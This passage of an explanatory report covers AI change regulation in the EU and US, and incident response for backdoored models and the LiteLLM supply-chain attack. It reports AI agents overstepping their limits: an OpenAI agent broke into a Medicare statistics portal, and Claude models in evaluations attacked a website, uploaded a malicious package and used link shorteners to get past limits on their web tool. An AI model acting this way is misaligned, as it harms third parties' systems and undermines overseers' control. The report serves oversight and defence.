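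The word "affects" in the definition is harder to interpret. If a change affects compliance only when the system stops meeting a requirement, the rule is nearly useless, because the provider would reassess only systems it already knew had failed. If any possible effect counts, almost every unplanned change to a language model needs a new assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports the broad reading, because it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. A sensible provider would test the change against each requirement and keep the results, but the Act sets no threshold below which a change doesn't count.

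Article 25 determines who has to do this work. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, explains that another company can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A broker that bought the insurer's pricing assistant and rebuilt half of it could become its provider. The insurer is already the provider of any assistant it builds and runs under its own name.

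The postponement that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 is now law. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2028 for AI in other regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This delays Article 25, which is in Section 3. Article 43 is in Section 5, but a new assessment would have nothing to check until the requirements in Section 2 apply, so in practice it has to wait too.

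Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, until someone significantly changes their design. This gives the insurer a reason to launch its pricing assistant before December 2027 and then leave it unchanged, even if changes would improve it.

### The one-third compute threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind these assistants. Providers of these models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 postponement for high-risk systems does not affect them.

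A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The company's duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

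Training compute is measured in FLOPs, which are single calculations with decimal numbers. A common estimate is 6 × weights × tokens. Suppose the insurer downloads a model with 8 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

One-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of claims letters: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

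The insurer's training compute is about 1/170,000 of the threshold. To cross it, the insurer would have to train on more than five trillion tokens. Freshfields reports that if a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The insurer would be far below either.

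The European Commission intends modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the compute threshold achieves that. It is easy to calculate and spares thousands of small developers from duties designed for AI laboratories. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. In tests by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo many refusals, yet it would never approach the threshold. The same fine-tuning could still be a substantial modification of a high-risk system that contains the model, because the rule on substantial modification depends on the effect of the change.

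### Model changes at US banks

American banking regulators publish guidance on how banks should validate their models, rather than approving each model themselves. On 17 April 2026 they replaced the guidance in force since 2011, which called for banks to review each model at least once a year. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, sets no interval. The timing depends on factors including the "frequency and scope of model changes". Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it before validation if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

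A bank that uses a vendor's model still has to understand its design, development data and performance, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The bank should keep comparing the model's output with actual outcomes, and document and justify any customisation. The guidance also covers drift, because it includes monitoring models as the bank's customers, products and markets change. A rule that applies only when somebody modifies the software would not cover drift.

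The guidance itself is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

They also left out generative and agentic AI, so the guidance covers the bank's conventional fraud model but not its disputes assistant. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, attributes the omission to how fast the technology is changing. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but the omission leaves the systems that change most often with the least guidance on change.

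The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on 4 November, when it published a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework covers generative AI and agents under the name "Super Intelligence", which a recent executive order introduced. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no requirements for banks, but a bank "may" reassess each use before deployment and when material changes occur. The framework bases risk on the consequences of failure and on how much authority the system has, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

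### Five changes under three sets of rules

Suppose the makers of the triage and pricing assistants both planned only for quarterly fine-tuning and monthly updates to the document store. The table shows whether each change would call for a new FDA submission, a new EU assessment (once the duties apply) or a new review at the bank. The bank's review would be voluntary.

| Change | Triage assistant, FDA | Pricing assistant, EU | Disputes assistant, US bank |
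|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes, if it affects compliance or alters the purpose | Advisable if it gives the assistant new powers |
| Refreshed document store | No, if the maker follows the plan | No, if the update matches the documentation | Advisable if refund rules change |
| Compressed model | Depends on test results | Depends on the meaning of "affects" | Depends on test results |
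| Fine-tune | No, if the maker follows the plan | No, if it matches the documentation | Advisable |
| Unannounced provider update | Unclear | Possibly, but the insurer may not know | Advisable once the bank notices |

Some prompt edits are easy to classify. Deleting the instruction to treat chest pain as urgent could obviously harm patients, so the triage company would need a new clearance. If the insurer added a sentence telling its household claims assistant to suggest health insurance premiums as well, the assistant would become high-risk under the EU AI Act, even though the model had not changed. Most edits are less serious than these but more significant than correcting a spelling mistake. Anthropic needed a wider set of tests to discover that its limit on the length of Claude Code's answers had done harm, which a lawyer could not have predicted by comparing the old and new prompts.

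The document store is difficult to plan for because nobody can describe a medical guideline before it is written. The triage company's plan can name the source and the tests, but the next guideline might reverse the advice on chest pain. It is debatable whether that would still be the "specific" modification the FDA reviewed. In the EU, the exemption in Article 43(4) refers to systems that continue to learn, and an assistant with fixed weights and new documents may not be learning in that sense. The insurer could instead rely on Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes without mentioning learning.

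Compression raises the question of how small an effect can be and still require a new approval. Suppose compression lowers the pricing assistant's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, as it did for the Llama model that Cai and colleagues tested. The assistant may still meet the insurer's declared accuracy, but under the broad reading of "affects" it may need a new approval anyway. The general-purpose threshold is irrelevant here because ordinary compression involves little or no training.

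The plans make clear whether a fine-tune needs a new approval, as long as it resembles the ones the makers described. The triage company couldn't use its plan to fine-tune a different language model on the same messages, because the FDA authorised changes only to the old one. At the bank, fine-tuning a vendor's language model would clearly count as customisation if the April guidance covered language models. It doesn't, but it does cover the fraud model, so the bank has to apply the guidance to the fraud model and its own judgement to the language model.

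All three sets of rules work worst when a provider updates its model without notice. The FDA's regulation on 510(k) submissions applies to a device that is "about to be" significantly changed, which assumes that the maker knows beforehand. A change control plan doesn't help, because the triage company never ran its protocol on the new version. In the EU, the definition of substantial modification does not depend on who made the change, so the insurer might need a new assessment because its supplier updated the model. The supplier, however, would have no new model to register, because the Commission's guidelines always treat later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains.

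Pinning a model snapshot prevents unexpected changes, but the company must replace the snapshot before the provider retires it. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers. If a provider gave 182 days' notice of a snapshot's retirement, as OpenAI did for its image models, the triage company would have at most 92 days to choose a replacement, adapt its prompts, test everything and submit the application.

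Contracts may be a better remedy than any of these rules. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes a US government purchasing clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 and combines notice of model changes, access to the successor model and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure but warns them not to assume they have the government's bargaining power. The insurer might get notice of a change but not early access to the new model.

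### The case for approval in advance

Supporters of change control plans argue that they allow both safety and speed. The argument has four premises.

1. The maker can describe now the changes it will want to make later.
2. It can choose tests that an unsafe version would fail.
3. The regulator can judge the description and the tests before the new version exists.
4. The maker will follow the plan.

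If all four are true, a separate review of each version adds delay without catching any more problems. The delay can harm patients. Suppose a new version of the triage assistant catches 98% of urgent cases and the old one catches 96%. If the clinics receive 10,000 urgent messages during a 90-day review, the old version would miss about 200 more of them than the new one.

The usual objection to the first premise is that the most important changes are often unforeseen. The triage company can plan its quarterly fine-tuning, but it can't plan for a new kind of attack or a replacement model that doesn't exist yet. This limits how much time a plan can save but doesn't make it unsafe, since an unforeseen change still has to go through the ordinary process. Some urgent changes also have an easier path. FDA guidance from 2017 indicates that a software change made only to strengthen cybersecurity,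 or only to return a device to its last cleared specification, usually needs no new 510(k), so the company could undo a bad update quickly.

Unforeseen effects of a planned change are a more serious problem, and they count against the second premise. A plan that tests only how many urgent cases the assistant catches would allow the release of a fine-tuned version that had also started giving patients dangerous dosing advice. The maker would have followed the plan exactly, and the FDA would have authorised the release in advance without seeing the result. Similarly, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o because none of its tests measured flattery.

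The third premise depends heavily on the second, because a regulator can easily check that a test set is large and separate from the training data but can't easily see which test is missing. On the fourth premise, FDA Law Blog asks whether the agency would reject a company's plan if inspections had shown that the company controlled design changes poorly. Rejecting it would be reasonable, since the scheme relies on the company to stop its own release when a version fails.

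The argument is therefore strongest for a narrow model with one measurable job, such as finding fractures in X-rays, where most dangerous failures show up as wrong answers on a test set. It is much weaker for an assistant that can write anything. The triage company could strengthen its plan by testing behaviour that the fine-tuning isn't supposed to change, having doctors read a random sample of answers, and giving each version to a few clinics first. These steps might add three weeks to a quarterly update, but the update would still be far quicker than a new submission.

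## Responding when a component is compromised or a model goes wrong

Testing and approval will not stop every bad component from reaching customers. Suppose the insurer discovers that its claims model recommends payment whenever a message mentions a copper weathervane. The insurer has already paid some false claims, and more of these messages are arriving. Incident response means limiting the harm, removing the cause, restoring a safe service and telling the people who need to know.

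### The phases of incident response

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2012 guide to computer security incidents divides the response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A 2025 revision reorganized the advice under six broader functions, but a team can still use the older phases to order its work. The table splits the third phase into its parts.

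| Phase | What the insurer does | What is harder with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Keeps old versions, an off switch and a list of contacts | Staff must be able to take over the model's work |
| Detection and analysis | Finds the bad payments and what they have in common | A wrong recommendation looks like any other, and drift can look like an attack |
| Containment | Stops the model from recommending payments | Another company may run the model |
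| Eradication | Removes the cause | The weights contain no faulty line to delete |
| Recovery | Restores the service gradually | Tests that lack the trigger cannot confirm the repair |
| Post-incident activity | Works out how the fault got in | The insurer may be unable to reproduce the bad answers |

An engineer who finds a bug in ordinary software can often repair it the same day. With a language model, nobody knows which of its billions of weights to change, and the only thorough repair may be to train it again. For the model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that takes about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. A processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would need 500,000 hours. A thousand of them would take three weeks and, at $2 an hour each, cost $1 million.

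Retraining takes far less computing if the poison arrived during the insurer's own fine-tuning. Repeating that fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of claims letters, with the poisoned ones removed, would take one processor about an hour. Finding out when the poison got in is therefore worth some effort before anyone chooses a remedy.

Repairing the original model also does not fix models that other people have already derived from it, so the insurer has to check its own records for any models derived from the faulty one.

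If an outside provider hosts the model, the insurer can stop sending it requests but cannot repair it or restore an earlier version. The insurer needs a switch in its own software that diverts claims from the model to human handlers, and enough handlers to receive them. It should also save the bad answers and the requests that produced them straight away, because the provider may correct the fault within hours, and after that nobody outside the provider can reproduce it.

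### Going back, filtering or retraining

Going back to an earlier version is usually the fastest complete remedy, but it works only if that version is clean and the insurer has kept everything it needs to run. The previous checkpoint will work if last month's fine-tuning introduced the weathervane rule, but if the rule came from the developer's web data, every checkpoint the insurer can download may contain it.

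Within an hour, engineers could install a filter that sends every message mentioning a weathervane to a human handler. A few honest customers with damaged weathervanes would wait longer for an answer. But the backdoor would remain, and other words may trigger it too. During the investigation, it is safer to have the payment software require a human's approval for every claim, though this removes most of the benefit of having the model.

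Retraining on clean data removes the cause if the developer can find all the poisoned examples. There is some evidence that leaving material out from the start works better than removing it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after training. But the researchers knew which subject to look for, and the search is much harder for a developer who knows only that something in 15 trillion tokens is harmful.

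### How complete unlearning is

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without training it again from the beginning.

Training examples can be removed exactly from some small models. In *Machine Unlearning*, a 2019 paper, Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each part and combined the models' answers. To remove an example, they retrained only the model that had seen it. On a set of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything. The insurer could build its fraud model this way, but it would have to do so before the incident. The method also suits a few deletion requests better than an attack. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned claims at random over 20 parts, every part would almost certainly contain at least one, and the insurer would have to retrain all 20 models.

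Researchers usually rely on approximate unlearning methods for language models, which adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to do badly on the unwanted examples while still doing well on others. In the most relevant test, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tried several of these methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget.

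Studies of removing facts, rather than the effects of poisoned data, have found that much of what a model appears to forget is still in its weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly forgotten. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which could not be inferred from the ones used in fine-tuning. Łucki and colleagues found that training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the dangerous knowledge that one leading unlearning method had suppressed.

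Compression can have the same effect. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. At full precision, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but after compression to four bits per weight they kept 83%.

The insurer fine-tunes models on claims letters and compresses them to save money, so its own routine maintenance might restore a behaviour that unlearning had hidden, even if no attacker touches its copy. These results concern facts rather than backdoors, so the percentages may not carry over, but an insurer that cannot list the triggers cannot check whether unlearning has removed a backdoor. Unlearning is therefore best used as a temporary measure, together with a human check on payments, while the insurer retrains or replaces the model.

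### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

When the faulty component is a software package, going back to an old version is easy, but much of the harm is already done by then. The second compromise of the LiteLLM gateway library in 2026 is a good example because the company described its own mistakes in detail. It published its account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (LiteLLM, 2026), on 23 October, two days after the attack.

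On 27 May, the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys that needed revoking (disabling), but they never revoked the master key.

The tool was an experimental platform for AI agents that proposed changes to the company's code. To do this, it held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organisation. On 10 October, 136 days after the exposure, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token. GitHub treated the token as if it had already passed two-factor authentication, so it did not ask for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes.

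The attacker then ran automated jobs in the company's private projects to collect more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. Next, the attacker tried to make the project that builds LiteLLM's releases fetch code from another repository, but could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. The other repository was under an account called Berri-AI instead of BerriAI, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), a German report on the attack.

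A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, to publish fixes more often, the company had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. On 21 October the official pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with the attacker's code inside.

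The package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, about 104 minutes, and the container images stayed up longer. Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean account of the attack, reports that they were removed from GitHub's registry at 13:51 and from Docker Hub, the main public site for such images, at 14:20. LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, before six in the morning in California, and had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images. Having another person on call with the right password might have saved almost an hour.

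### Which control would have stopped the attack

| Step | Control that could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The company published the master key | Revoking the key |
| The attacker took the owner's token from the agent platform | Giving the platform its own account, with permission only to propose changes |
| Automated jobs revealed the engineers' tokens | Keeping long-lived tokens out of those jobs |
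| The owner's token switched off the project's restrictions | A restriction that no single account could remove |
| Two stolen tokens started and approved the release | The office device, unless the attacker removed that rule too |
| Users installed the release | Waiting a few days before installing |

Revoking the key would have been by far the easiest of these steps, and the company had more than four months to do it. Overwriting the file was not enough, because anyone could have copied the key while it was public. The insurer should list "revoked" as a separate item, with a name and a time beside it, and somebody should then try the old key to confirm that it fails.

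LiteLLM points out that even if the approval rule had not been relaxed, the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. The company believes the attacker preferred to use the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left conspicuous entries in the audit log. The office device might therefore have given staff another chance to notice the attack. I doubt it would have helped much, because the attacker had already overridden the restrictions on the release project, a step LiteLLM calls noisy, and the company still discovered the attack only after publication.

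A stronger rule would have depended on something outside the GitHub owner's control. For instance, if users' installers had required a second signature made on the office device, the pipeline's signature alone would not have been enough. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored signing key. This leaves one fewer secret to steal, but the October attacker did not need to steal the key because the official pipeline applied the signature.

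Comparing the package with its public source could also have exposed the attack. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a line in one configuration file that was not in LiteLLM's public code. The line added three files to the finished package. An automatic comparison would have needed some tuning to ignore harmless differences in four other files. Earlier, clean releases had the same differences.

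### What LiteLLM's users had to do

The malicious code collected cloud passwords, login keys, browser passwords and the keys to AI services that LiteLLM keeps in its database. It ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. The usual first command for checking or replacing a package is a Python program, so running it would have started the malware again. The following steps summarize the advice that KIberblick collected from LiteLLM and security researchers.

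1. Check for version 1.107.0 without starting Python, by searching the disk for the package's folder and the added files. For a container, compare the image's hash with the published one.
2. Stop the malware's background process and delete its files. Rebuilding the whole environment with version 1.106.2 is safer.
3. Replace every secret the machine could reach, including database passwords, cloud credentials and the keys for each AI provider.
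4. Search network logs for connections to the attacker's web address, which resembled LiteLLM's own, and cloud logs for use of the stolen credentials from elsewhere.

The insurer needed to remove the malware before replacing its keys, because otherwise the malware could have stolen the new ones. The insurer should also have copied the disk and the logs before deleting anything, since it might later need to show which customers' data the attacker could have reached.

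Finding no traces on a machine would not have proved it was safe, because restarting a container can erase them. KIberblick therefore recommends replacing the secrets in any doubtful case. Speed also mattered, because the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models they could reach, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

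The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, though Park notes that these include copies made by mirror sites and automated build systems. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

A three-day cooldown, or a lock file that listed an older version, would have spared the insurer all of this work.

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

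In the LiteLLM case, outsiders found the problem within hours because the malicious code was public. When a model does something harmful during a company's own tests, the only record may be in that company's logs, and the victim may not know it happened.

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

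| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 92 |

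OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. That may excuse some of the first 54 days, but it does not explain why the company took another 29 days to email the agency whose system its agent had entered. It sent the email at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Phoning the agency's 24-hour security centre would have been faster.

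According to the email to Services Australia, the model had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. The practical danger was that others could have exploited the same weakness for nearly three months.

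The government disclosed the breach in late September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports officials' anger at the delay, and Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, adds that three other government systems may have been affected. The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the government was slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from one agency's inbox to the Prime Minister's office.

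Detection also came late when an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, an incident OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic has also had to search old records to find out what its models did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found safety evaluations in which Claude reached the open internet. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside partner that supplied all the tests had misconfigured the environment. In one case the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and in another it attacked a real company's website in four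 separate runs.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes a second group of cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

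Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier cyber incidents. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sensible, but without the names readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of how serious the cases were.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is the simplest kind of containment, and it doesn't require anyone to change the weights or understand why the model acted as it did. It also makes the tests less realistic, because an agent that will browse the web for customers can't do so in those evaluations. The insurer would face the same choice if its claims agent began submitting forms on builders' websites.

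### Reporting deadlines in the EU, California and New York

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting such incidents. They cover different companies and harms, and two have little or no practical force yet.

| Law | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developer to the EU's AI Office and national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | In force |
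| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to a national authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread cases or for critical infrastructure | In practice, waits for the high-risk rules |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Maker of a digital product to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | In force since 11 September 2026 |
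| California's frontier AI law | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York's financial cybersecurity rules | Banks and insurers to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | In force |

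The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, and ten days after a death. Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The EU did not postpone that duty, but, like the rule on new assessments, it will have no practical effect on uses such as health insurance pricing until December 2027.

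California's law covers only developers of the largest models, and it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a risk much more likely. New York amended its law to resemble California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

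The Medicare breach would probably not have been covered by any of these rules. Nobody died or was injured, New York's RAISE Act was not in force, and the EU's duties are hard to apply to an internal agent that entered an Australian server. Even if one of the deadlines had applied, it would have started only when OpenAI discovered the breach. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email, but would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. A company that rarely searches its logs can therefore meet every deadline and still report a breach long after it began.

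The report would also have gone to a regulator in Brussels or California, and neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. For an agent that can reach other people's computers, a duty to notify their owners would be more useful than any of the deadlines in the table. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and could include such a duty in it.

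### Who has to tell whom

LiteLLM's maintainers do not know who downloads the free package, so they could only publish a warning. If the insurer had installed the October release, it would have had to find that warning itself. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users as well as the authorities, and it would probably cover a company that sells a gateway in the EU. Even then, a public notice may be the only way to reach anonymous users.

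Under UK data protection law, the insurer must tell the Information Commissioner's Office about a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them too. A company that handles personal data on the insurer's behalf must report a breach to the insurer without undue delay. The copied keys and passwords might give access to the claims database, so the insurer could not assume that it had lost only its own secrets.

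Companies hear less reliably about faults in hosted models. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a company that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and a provider that corrects or withdraws a system must tell the companies that use it. No similar rule covers the household claims assistant. A developer that reports an incident to California does not have to tell its customers, and the state keeps individual reports confidential. The insurer's contract should therefore require the provider to report any incident that could affect the assistant's answers or the insurer's data, name a person on each side who will respond, and set a reporting deadline that runs from when the provider first suspects an incident.

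Early reports will often be wrong. In its first posts, LiteLLM suggested that the attacker had found a token in the logs of an exposed internal system, and KIberblick repeated this as a likely but unconfirmed cause. Two days later, the company traced the attack to the key from May. It left the early posts online with a note that some of their statements had proved inaccurate. Posting early was better than waiting, because users needed to replace their secrets on the first day, however the attacker had got in. The two-stage deadline in the Cyber Resilience Act allows for this, since a company can send a short warning before it knows the cause.

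On 27 October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that will give some organisations fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before the public gets them, because a published fix can also help attackers. This protects the organisations with early access, but everyone else runs vulnerable software without knowing it, and anyone with early access could leak or misuse the fix. The arrangement is easier to defend if the private period lasts days rather than weeks and LiteLLM ends it at the first sign that attackers know about the flaw.
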